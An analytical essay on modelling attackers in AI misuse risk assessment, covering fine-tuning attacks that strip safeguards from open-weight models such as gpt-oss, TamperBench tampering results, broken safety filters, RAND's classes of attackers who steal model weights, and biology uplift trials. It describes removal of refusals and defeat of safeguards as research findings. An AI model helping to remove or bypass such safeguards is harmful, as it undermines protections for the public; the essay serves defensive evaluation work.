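They think the links between these groups matter more than any one group. Once a professional team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have already appeared since its release. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves at release.

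This needs two qualifications. First, Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models need substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A novice may be able to download an altered model but not run it, unless somebody else hosts it. Second, the people best able to make a model dangerous may not want to share it. A government that fine-tuned one for a secret weapons programme would have little reason to post it online. The models that reach ordinary users therefore depend on the most capable person willing to publish, who may be much less capable than the strongest attacker.

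### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of other recent open models had estimated harm by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They specified an attacker who has technical expertise and good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data, and can spend perhaps seven figures in US dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The last condition makes sense because someone who could train such a model wouldn't need OpenAI's.

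The researchers removed the model's refusals and trained it further on biology tasks, which it could use a web browser to complete. They trained another version on 264 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. They then compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

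The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking, and none completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either field even after this fine-tuning. METR (2025), a research non-profit, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

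This design uses two attackers, an expert who alters the model and a novice who gets help from it. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice would probably have, which helps them estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get. If the experts' version can't give novices enough help to cross the threshold, a version novices make themselves shouldn't be able to either.

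It is less clear that the researchers reached the true worst case. They acknowledge that they may have fallen short because their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. A national laboratory with its own data might do better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. An upper bound from August 2025 also holds only for the training methods OpenAI had then, and anyone can apply later methods to the same weights.

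The comparison with other open models probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the other models in the same way. They concluded that its release added little risk beyond that of the models already available. But they warned other developers to consider absolute risk too, since a series of releases could each add a little risk and together bring open models to a dangerous level.

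Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by mid-October 2025. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten language model families released that year that had been downloaded most by then, and only the gpt-oss report described tests under tampering. Their count ends about two months after the gpt-oss release, and other companies may have run tests without reporting them. Opinion has since shifted. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine families whose reports described no such tests, but in a 2026 framework written with Concordia AI, Z.AI calls hostile fine-tuning tests a necessary step before releasing weights.

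### Mickens's objection and the problem of ranking

The computer scientist James Mickens ridiculed this way of thinking in a 2014 essay, *This World of Ours*. He divides attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everybody else. Someone facing everybody else will probably be fine if they choose a good password and ignore suspicious emails. Someone facing the Mossad can do nothing, and Mickens jokes that if the agency can't read your messages, it will replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like one. Advice built around the Mossad is therefore unnecessary for the first person and too weak to protect the second.

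Mickens makes a serious point that strong protection can be tedious, and that people stop using it when it is. AI safeguards have a similar problem. Nasr and colleagues found that filters couldn't catch many of the successful attacks without flagging many more innocent requests. A developer that tightened its filters until no expert could get past them might turn away many honest biologists, while a state with its own weapons scientists continued its work without the model.

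However, Mickens is writing about people who choose their own protection, whereas the designer of a messaging protocol chooses for everybody who uses it. People whose phones encrypt messages automatically are safe from a jealous ex-partner on the same network, without needing to know that the designers planned for a much stronger attacker. Assuming the strongest attacker works well when the resulting protection puts almost no burden on users, as is now true of encryption. Nobody has yet found a safeguard for language models that is as strong with so little burden.

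A test that every system fails also can't help anyone choose between systems. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TamperBench* when they gave an attacker full access to the weights of 21 open models, including five with added defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings of each. They counted a result only if the model kept most of its general ability, because a model that answers everything badly isn't much of a threat. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that made them most harmful.

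Hossain and colleagues therefore also report each model's average score across the malicious attacks, which they treat as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need to do. The average is useful, but it departs from the pure worst case, because the amount of searching matters only if some attackers will give up. UL's safe ratings depart from it in the same way, and RAND's classes of operation against model weights likewise distinguish several attackers. A safeguard that takes an expert a month to defeat is better than one that takes ten minutes, even though both fail against an attacker with unlimited time.

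### What a worst-case test measures

Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that they are measuring the defence, and that others should estimate who will attack it. People who are good at breaking filters have no special knowledge of how many terrorists there are or how patient they might be. If they build guesses about this into the test, a reader can't tell whether a good score reflects a strong defence or an optimistic guess. Wallace and colleagues divide the work similarly, presenting their results as one input to OpenAI's decision, alongside threat models and the available safeguards, and not as a final judgement of the risk.

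This reply is much more convincing when a system passes than when it fails. Let *q*(*a*) be the chance that attacker *a* gets past a defence, and let *q*\* be the chance for the strongest attacker within the stated limits. Then

*q*(*a*) ≤ *q*\* for every weaker attacker *a*

If *q*\* is close to zero, the developer can rely on the defence without knowing who will attack it. If *q*\* is close to one, a weaker attacker could have almost any chance of success. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are in this position. Their results are good reason not to rely on any of these defences alone against a capable attacker, but they don't show how many novices a filter would turn away. To measure that, testers have to match their effort to a novice's.

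Even a precise worst-case figure can be meaningless until the attacker is specified. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of their professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced group searching published code for flaws on its own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

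## Attacker tiers in security standards

Many security standards divide attackers, or the attacks they can carry out, into tiers, because a worst-case test doesn't measure how many weaker attackers a defence would stop. A supplier can state the highest tier its product resists, and buyers can compare that with the attackers they expect to face. A town library and a defence ministry both need firewalls, but the library has no reason to pay for one that resists a foreign intelligence service.

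A common scale also prevents each supplier from picking an attacker that its own product already beats. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) makes a similar case for fixed levels in AI security. General cybersecurity frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, so organisations can differ widely on what it takes to stop the same attacker. RAND thinks this is reasonable when an organisation mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a breach could harm the public. It also accepts that a security team given fixed levels may work through the prescribed list and overlook what its own systems need.

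### How the Common Criteria scores an attack

Evaluators who certify IT products follow the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and they score attacks rather than attackers. For each way of breaking a product, they add up points for five things an attacker would need, and the total is the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two to six months 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 respectively, longer 19 |
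| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Time includes the time spent finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and can devise new attacks. Five proficient people working together still count as proficient. Knowledge of the product is restricted if the developer shares it under a confidentiality agreement, sensitive if only certain teams have it, and critical if only a few individuals do.

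The window of opportunity combines how long the attacker needs access with how many copies of the product the attack uses up. Access is easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult beyond that. An attack doesn't count if the window is too short for it, as when it needs two weeks and the key it targets changes every week. Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can easily download. Specialised equipment, such as extensive attack scripts or hundreds of linked PCs, takes some effort to buy or build. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

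The totals fall into five bands: Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A supplier chooses one of five levels of vulnerability testing, called VAN.1 to VAN.5, and the product passes only if every successful attack that the evaluators find scores high enough:

- VAN.1 and VAN.2: at least 10 points
- VAN.3: at least 14
- VAN.4: at least 20
- VAN.5: at least 25

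A product fails if a single low-effort attack succeeds, however well it resists everything else. A pass also covers fewer attacks than a buyer might assume. According to FMV, which certifies products in Sweden, a VAN.2 assessment gives assurance against attackers with Basic potential and leaves out attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

The manual includes a worked example of a system that people unlock with a number of four to six digits. The system forbids repeated digits and simple runs, which leaves 5,026 possibilities if everybody chooses four digits. An attacker who can try 60 an hour will need about 42 hours on average. A layman could do this with ordinary equipment, and the manual gives the attack one point. Its own table seems to give at least two, one for the time and one for easy access, but either total is far too low for the system to pass.

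The Common Criteria manual assigns no points for the attacker's motivation. It treats motivation as a reason to seek certification and to choose a particular level, because the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from motivation except at the extremes. In *Miller*, by contrast, the judge relied heavily on the fact that nobody was likely to care about old homelessness statistics.

### An attack that becomes easier

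Suppose an expert needs a month to extract a secret key from a payment terminal, using public knowledge, moderate access and specialised equipment. In the order of the table, the attack scores

4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18

This is in the Moderate band, so the terminal can pass at VAN.3. Now suppose that an AI model lets a merely proficient person do the same thing in a week. The score becomes

1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12

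This score is only Enhanced-Basic, so the terminal now fails at VAN.3 although nobody has changed it. Either improvement alone would have left the score at 15, and the terminal would still have passed. An evaluator who checks only whether AI has replaced the expert, or only whether it has saved time, might therefore miss that the two together make the terminal fail.

The score could fall further if the specialised equipment was mostly attack software. If somebody uses the model to write that software and posts it online, the equipment becomes standard, the total drops to 8, and the terminal fails at every level. The manual notes that people sometimes create and freely distribute attack tools that take little expertise to use. But an attack that requires critical knowledge and difficult access scores 21 for those two factors alone, so AI can't bring it below the High band unless it can work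 out the secret design or reduce the access needed.

A certificate therefore depends on the tools that existed when the evaluators assessed the product. When a product is built from components that already have certificates, the manual sensibly doesn't require evaluators to investigate old, publicly known flaws again unless it is apparent that an attack has become significantly easier, for instance because of new technology.

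The point values are conventions, which the manual describes as "not mathematically proven". It allows adjustments to suit the technology, and evaluators can choose values between those in the table. Other schemes also change which factors are scored separately. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compare the general method with the one for smartcards, which scores identifying an attack separately from exploiting it. More than four months of work is worth up to 6 points for identification and up to 10 for exploitation. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, treats the number of product samples and the window of opportunity as separate factors. An attack on the boundary between two bands could pass under one scheme and fail under another.

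The smartcard method's separation of finding an attack from carrying it out is worth copying for AI, since anyone can reuse a jailbreak that an expert took weeks to find. A single total for both steps reflects the first attacker's effort but overstates the effort needed by everyone who reuses the attack. GlobalPlatform's slides describe attacks that scale as catastrophic and note that existing methods don't really account for attacks with several parts.

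### RAND's five classes of operation

RAND created its scale specifically for protecting the weights of advanced AI models from theft. It defines five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by comparing an operation with what a team of a certain size and budget could carry out.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
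| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access, or an insider with access and far fewer resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
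| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several. A capable hacker group casually looking for easy victims, for example, is running an OC2 operation. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but there are only a handful of OC5 operations.

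Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateur attempts, one at SL2 can probably stop most OC2 operations, and so on. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 includes multifactor authentication and regular software updates. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and has outsiders test its defences. At SL3, it sharply limits how many people may use the weights and has them work through software that makes copying difficult.

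This is much more precise than most AI companies' descriptions of attackers who misuse a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a review by an industry association, found that the companies' thresholds for help with hacking mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced ones. Amazon is fairly specific, describing a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, but it doesn't include a budget or a deadline.

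### Where RAND's cut points came from

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and consulted experts in developing the five classes. It gives no calculation for the budgets, which are round numbers that rise by a factor of ten, then a hundred, then ten, then a hundred. RAND describes the classes as thresholds on a continuum, not as distinct groups, so a budget of $10,000 doesn't mark a natural boundary between attackers. RAND had to choose where to draw the lines, as nuclear regulators do when they set a design basis threat, the attack that a plant must be able to repel.

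The security levels have a firmer basis. RAND listed 38 routes by which someone might steal weights and kept a route only if there was evidence or expert testimony of real use, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. The experts then judged how feasible each route was for each attacker class. A score of 1 means that a single operation using that route has at most a 20% chance of success against an average technology company with SL1 security, and 5 means more than 80%. Bribery scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Placing a spy among job candidates scored 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

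RAND generally put each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. It then revised the lists with the experts, partly so that several layers of defence would overlap. The scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They agreed much more about the first three classes of attacker than about states, so the scores are least certain at the top of the scale, where a mistake could be most serious.

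The rule also doesn't account for the number of attempts. A score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%. If a route works 10% of the time and ten independent OC1 attackers try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. RAND warns that many attempts raise the total chance of success, but its classes measure the strength of one operation, not how many to expect.

### Labels for attackers already seen

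Version 2.1 of STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyberattacks, lets analysts label a threat actor's sophistication as none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator or strategic. The standards consortium OASIS adopted this version in 2021. Actors at the lowest level run tools they don't understand. An advanced actor can write tools that exploit publicly known flaws, an expert can find unknown ones, and a strategic actor, typically a state, can plant flaws in commercial products during design or manufacture.

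Analysts mostly apply these labels after observing a group's attacks. They therefore have better evidence than someone designing a defence against a future attacker, but the group may never have needed to use its best methods. RAND reports that most advanced state-level groups operate for years before anyone discovers them, so labels based on observed attacks will tend to be too low for the most capable attackers.

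STIX also records an actor's resources separately, on a scale from an individual to a government. An analyst can therefore describe a highly skilled person working alone, or a well-funded agency with mediocre hackers. RAND, which cites an earlier version of STIX, combines such attributes.

### Different attackers in the same tier

RAND acknowledges that its single scale simplifies differences in attackers' funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access. By definition, each class can do everything the classes below it can do, but real attackers don't always fit into one class. A retired security researcher working alone with $500 and six months to spare seems to fit OC1 by budget and OC3 by time, and may be more skilled than an OC2 attacker, so a company that classifies attackers by budget would prepare for a hobbyist instead.

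The Common Criteria also puts very different attackers in the same tier. With unlimited access, a layman who needs seven months and ordinary equipment scores 19, while a team of experts in several fields that needs one day and bespoke equipment scores 15. Both attacks are rated Moderate, but changing the key every month would stop only the layman.

Insiders fit least well into RAND's attacker classes. A disgruntled employee may have no money, no team and little hacking skill, yet is in the same class, OC3, as a crime syndicate. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. It scores OC3 on each attack route according to the class member best at that route, so the scores together describe a composite attacker with a syndicate's hacking skills and an employee's access. This is a cautious assumption,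 and a syndicate that bribes an employee would come close to matching the composite. But placing insiders in OC3 also means that SL2 doesn't cover them, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

RAND argues that a rough comparison is useful as long as readers can see what went into it. It asks readers to find the class that best fits the attacker they have in mind, then adjust their security where the two differ. Zhang goes further and profiles attackers on six attributes, with no overall rank. But a company can't easily promise to meet "level 4" if there are six different kinds of level, so RAND's single scale is probably better for public commitments, provided that the company also checks for attackers who are unusually strong in one respect.

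### Whether the RAND tiers still fit

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI models and kept the definitions of all five classes unchanged. But some of the feasibility judgements look different. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs (OC1) a score of 1 for compromising code that a company builds into its own software, whereas the 20 experts at a May 2025 workshop considered software supply-chain attacks feasible even for OC1. The two groups were considering the theft of different assets, so their judgements aren't strictly comparable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the workshop result mainly to defenders' mistakes, not to more sophisticated attackers, and they expect to revisit their assessments as capabilities advance.

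The stronger evidence of change comes from tests of AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, was designed to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Its 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants in RAND's earlier work of this kind generally struggled even with AI, and that the uplift was not statistically significant. After comparing AI agents with humans, they concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

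*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that AI will matter mainly because it eases the shortage of experts, which has been the main limit on what cyber operations achieve. RAND's attacker classes rise from one person to a thousand, so they largely measure the resource that Sulmeyer expects to become less scarce. If that is right, the number of people in an operation is a less reliable measure of its capability than it used to be.

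Other evidence suggests that AI has had a smaller effect. An analysis in Lawfare finds that automation makes attackers more efficient, especially weaker ones, but finds little evidence that it makes their operations more effective. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* similarly concludes that AI has made familiar methods such as phishing faster and cheaper without creating new kinds of attack. However, it also cites Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI, which means AI has made that step more effective as well as faster.

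Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) separates two effects of AI on attackers. (Irregular is a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, where one of the RAND report's authors worked.) AI can add expertise, so that a technical person who isn't a security expert can run a whole attack. It can also increase scale, so that a criminal group can send convincing phishing messages in far greater numbers. The first effect can move an attacker into a higher RAND class. The second may leave every operation in the same class but still increase the total danger, because the defender faces many more of them. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that cheaper attacks therefore change what counts as an adequate defense.

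RAND's definitions don't specify whether attackers have the tools of 2024 or current ones. An OC2 operation is roughly comparable to one capable person working for several weeks. If that person uses 2024 tools, the class represents a fixed level of capability, and AI moves some attackers into higher classes. If the person uses current tools, attackers stay in the same class but each class becomes more capable, so the scores and countermeasures from 2024 go out of date. Either way, a company that adopted the SL2 measures in 2024 and has changed nothing since can now stop fewer of the attackers it meant to stop.

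The distinctions between the lower classes will probably weaken first. OC1 and OC2 differ mostly in skill and time, which AI can supply. OC4 and OC5 also depend on spies, legal cover, intercepted communications and access that took decades to build. But AI could give a weaker attacker one of a state's strengths without the rest. Just Security raises the possibility that a mid-tier criminal group will acquire network skills now reserved for an elite unit of the US National Security Agency. A single scale represents such a group poorly, because it would be close to OC5 at breaking into networks but still OC3 at nearly everything else.

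RAND can deal with much of this by rescoring the routes and keeping the classes. In 2024 it marked seven routes as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and password cracking. It didn't include the discovery of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's vendor, and it gave amateurs a score of 1 on that route. Less than two years later, Frontier Model Forum found that nearly every company in its review treated an AI model's ability to find such flaws as a major threshold. If an amateur with an AI agent now has more than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting one, RAND's rule would move the corresponding countermeasures down to SL1.

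## Recruited stand-ins in biology uplift studies

RAND relied on experts to judge how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in stealing model weights. For biological misuse, researchers can partly measure how likely an attacker is to succeed. They recruit people who resemble a class of attacker to act as stand-ins, give a randomly chosen group of them access to an AI model, and set everyone the same harmless task.

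Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to the model, so the difference between their success rates is an estimate of uplift for people like the participants.

### The case for measuring

Testing a model by itself doesn't give either of these rates. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a beginner might not ask it the right questions, notice its mistakes or have the manual skill to follow its advice. Red-teaming has a similar gap. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teamers usually stop once a model produces something harmful, without checking whether anyone could use it, and that they rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

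Expert opinion has also been a poor substitute. Before the results of the largest laboratory trial were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated that 12% of novices would complete its core tasks with the internet alone, and 27% with AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of current risk as a result. The trial also provided a measured baseline for what novices can do, which had been a major point of disagreement.

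The first well-known studies of this kind, by RAND and OpenAI in early 2024, used written planning and research tasks and found no statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. Researchers have since added laboratory work and longer tasks, and have tested much stronger models.

### How the design describes the attacker

Anyone who designs such a trial has to describe an attacker, because each practical decision fixes some part of the description. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest laboratory trial so far, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their choices were:

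- Recruitment. Participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. About 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, about a third from other technical subjects and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere.
- Training. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to using language models, before anyone knew who would be allowed to use them. Apart from safety training, nobody received any laboratory instruction.
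- Time. There were 39 sessions of four hours, or 156 hours in all, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home.
- Help from other people. The researchers blocked email and messaging. Participants could read online forums but couldn't post questions.
- Equipment. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included irrelevant materials.
- Access. One group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.
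- Baseline. The other group had the internet without any AI, including the AI summaries that search engines now show.
- Pay. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol.

The attacker in this trial is therefore a young person, usually a science student, who works alone for half of each weekday over eight weeks. They have AI models without safeguards and a professional laboratory, but nobody to ask for advice. Few real attackers fit this description, since someone with access to such a laboratory could normally email a colleague. The restrictions made sense for isolating the effect of AI, but other attackers could gain more or less from the same models.

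Changing the baseline can change the measured uplift even if the participants stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview defines uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. That definition includes all improvement since 2023, most of which would be excluded if the baseline were last year's models.

How a study pays its participants can affect both cheating and effort. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on written and computing problems. Most of those who did the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage, with no reward for good results. They therefore had little reason to cheat by using AI when they weren't supposed to, but also little reason to try hard, whereas an attacker presumably cares a great deal about succeeding.

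The task also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the scientific paper that one of the problems was based on, so in effect they tested an attacker who had already found it. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the measured uplift, because finding the paper may be the hardest part for a beginner.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The five tasks resembled the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used materials that don't cause disease. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced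 them.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, chance could easily have hidden a real effect. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

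The other measures are more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a ratio of 1.25 that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because attendance might depend on how well the work was going and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

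After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group did better at all but one, the final step of DNA assembly. These figures probably indicate a modest benefit, but an analysis chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence than the main test.

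Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them more didn't do noticeably better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

In the internet group, five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core tasks without AI or a teacher, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells. This doesn't mean they could have built a dangerous virus, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and never asked anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. But an uplift near zero doesn't imply that a novice's chance of success is near zero, so a safety case may need both figures.

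### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many readers took the trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that is the main obstacle, a better chatbot won't help much. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this explanation by reading the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

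They began with the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the work by hand. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which seemed to show that people knew what to do but couldn't do it at the bench.

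The notebooks showed, however, that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone according to what they used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for people with a workable plan may have been as high as 41%.

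This is a significant correction, but the 41% figure has limits. Nobody knows whether the other 31 people would have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, in which case the figure overstates the others' chance of success. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle.

On the optimistic assumption that all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This matters because the next model release can improve the advice but not a beginner's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. The 2026 models also handle badly worded questions much better than the 2025 models did. A novice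 who asks vague questions and has learned nothing new may therefore be a more capable attacker with a 2026 model than with a 2025 one.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so defenders shouldn't count on inexperience to stop people. The cell-culture results give this some support, since specialists had expected that task to be hard to learn without a mentor, but the very low completion rates for the whole sequence are evidence against it. It seems reasonable to expect inexperience to stop most beginners from succeeding within a couple of months, but not to assume that it will stop all of them.

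### Novices on knowledge tests

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects on computer-based tasks. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience mostly did one long computing task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding problems. Across eight sets of problems, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

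Four of the eight sets also had scores from experts, who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so many participants would have done better by submitting a model's answer unchanged.

Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models probably don't explain most of the gap in results. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A model can answer a written question on its own, so the person mainly has to pass the answer on, whereas in a laboratory the person has to do the work. A stand-in's background therefore probably matters less in a written test than in laboratory work, and a written test is a better measure of what a model knows than of what a particular attacker could do with it.

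Multiples can also exaggerate the contrast. The newsletter article *Novice Uplift?* notes the low base rates behind the fourfold figure. Participants got about 5% of answers right without models and 17% with them, a gain of 12 percentage points. (The rounded rates give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published multiple is probably a statistical estimate and not a simple ratio.) In the Active Site trial, the ratio of 1.25 for cell culture corresponds to a gain of 13.5 points. The two outcomes are too different to compare directly, but the example shows why a developer should report both success rates and not only their ratio.

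### Trained biologists as stand-ins

Anthropic has mostly recruited people with PhDs. In the trial it reports for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six people worked with the internet alone, ten with Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve with a version of Mythos Preview without its trained refusals.

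Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet group's. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic adds that an expert could find the procedure difficult even with a perfect protocol.

An earlier trial shows why such averages call for caution. Ten people who used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the people who used its successor. The newer model is unlikely to have been worse at this. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, a few strong or weak participants could account for the difference.

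Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols with no human participant. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols biologists wrote with the same model. Even PhD-level training in biology seems to have added little on this written task.

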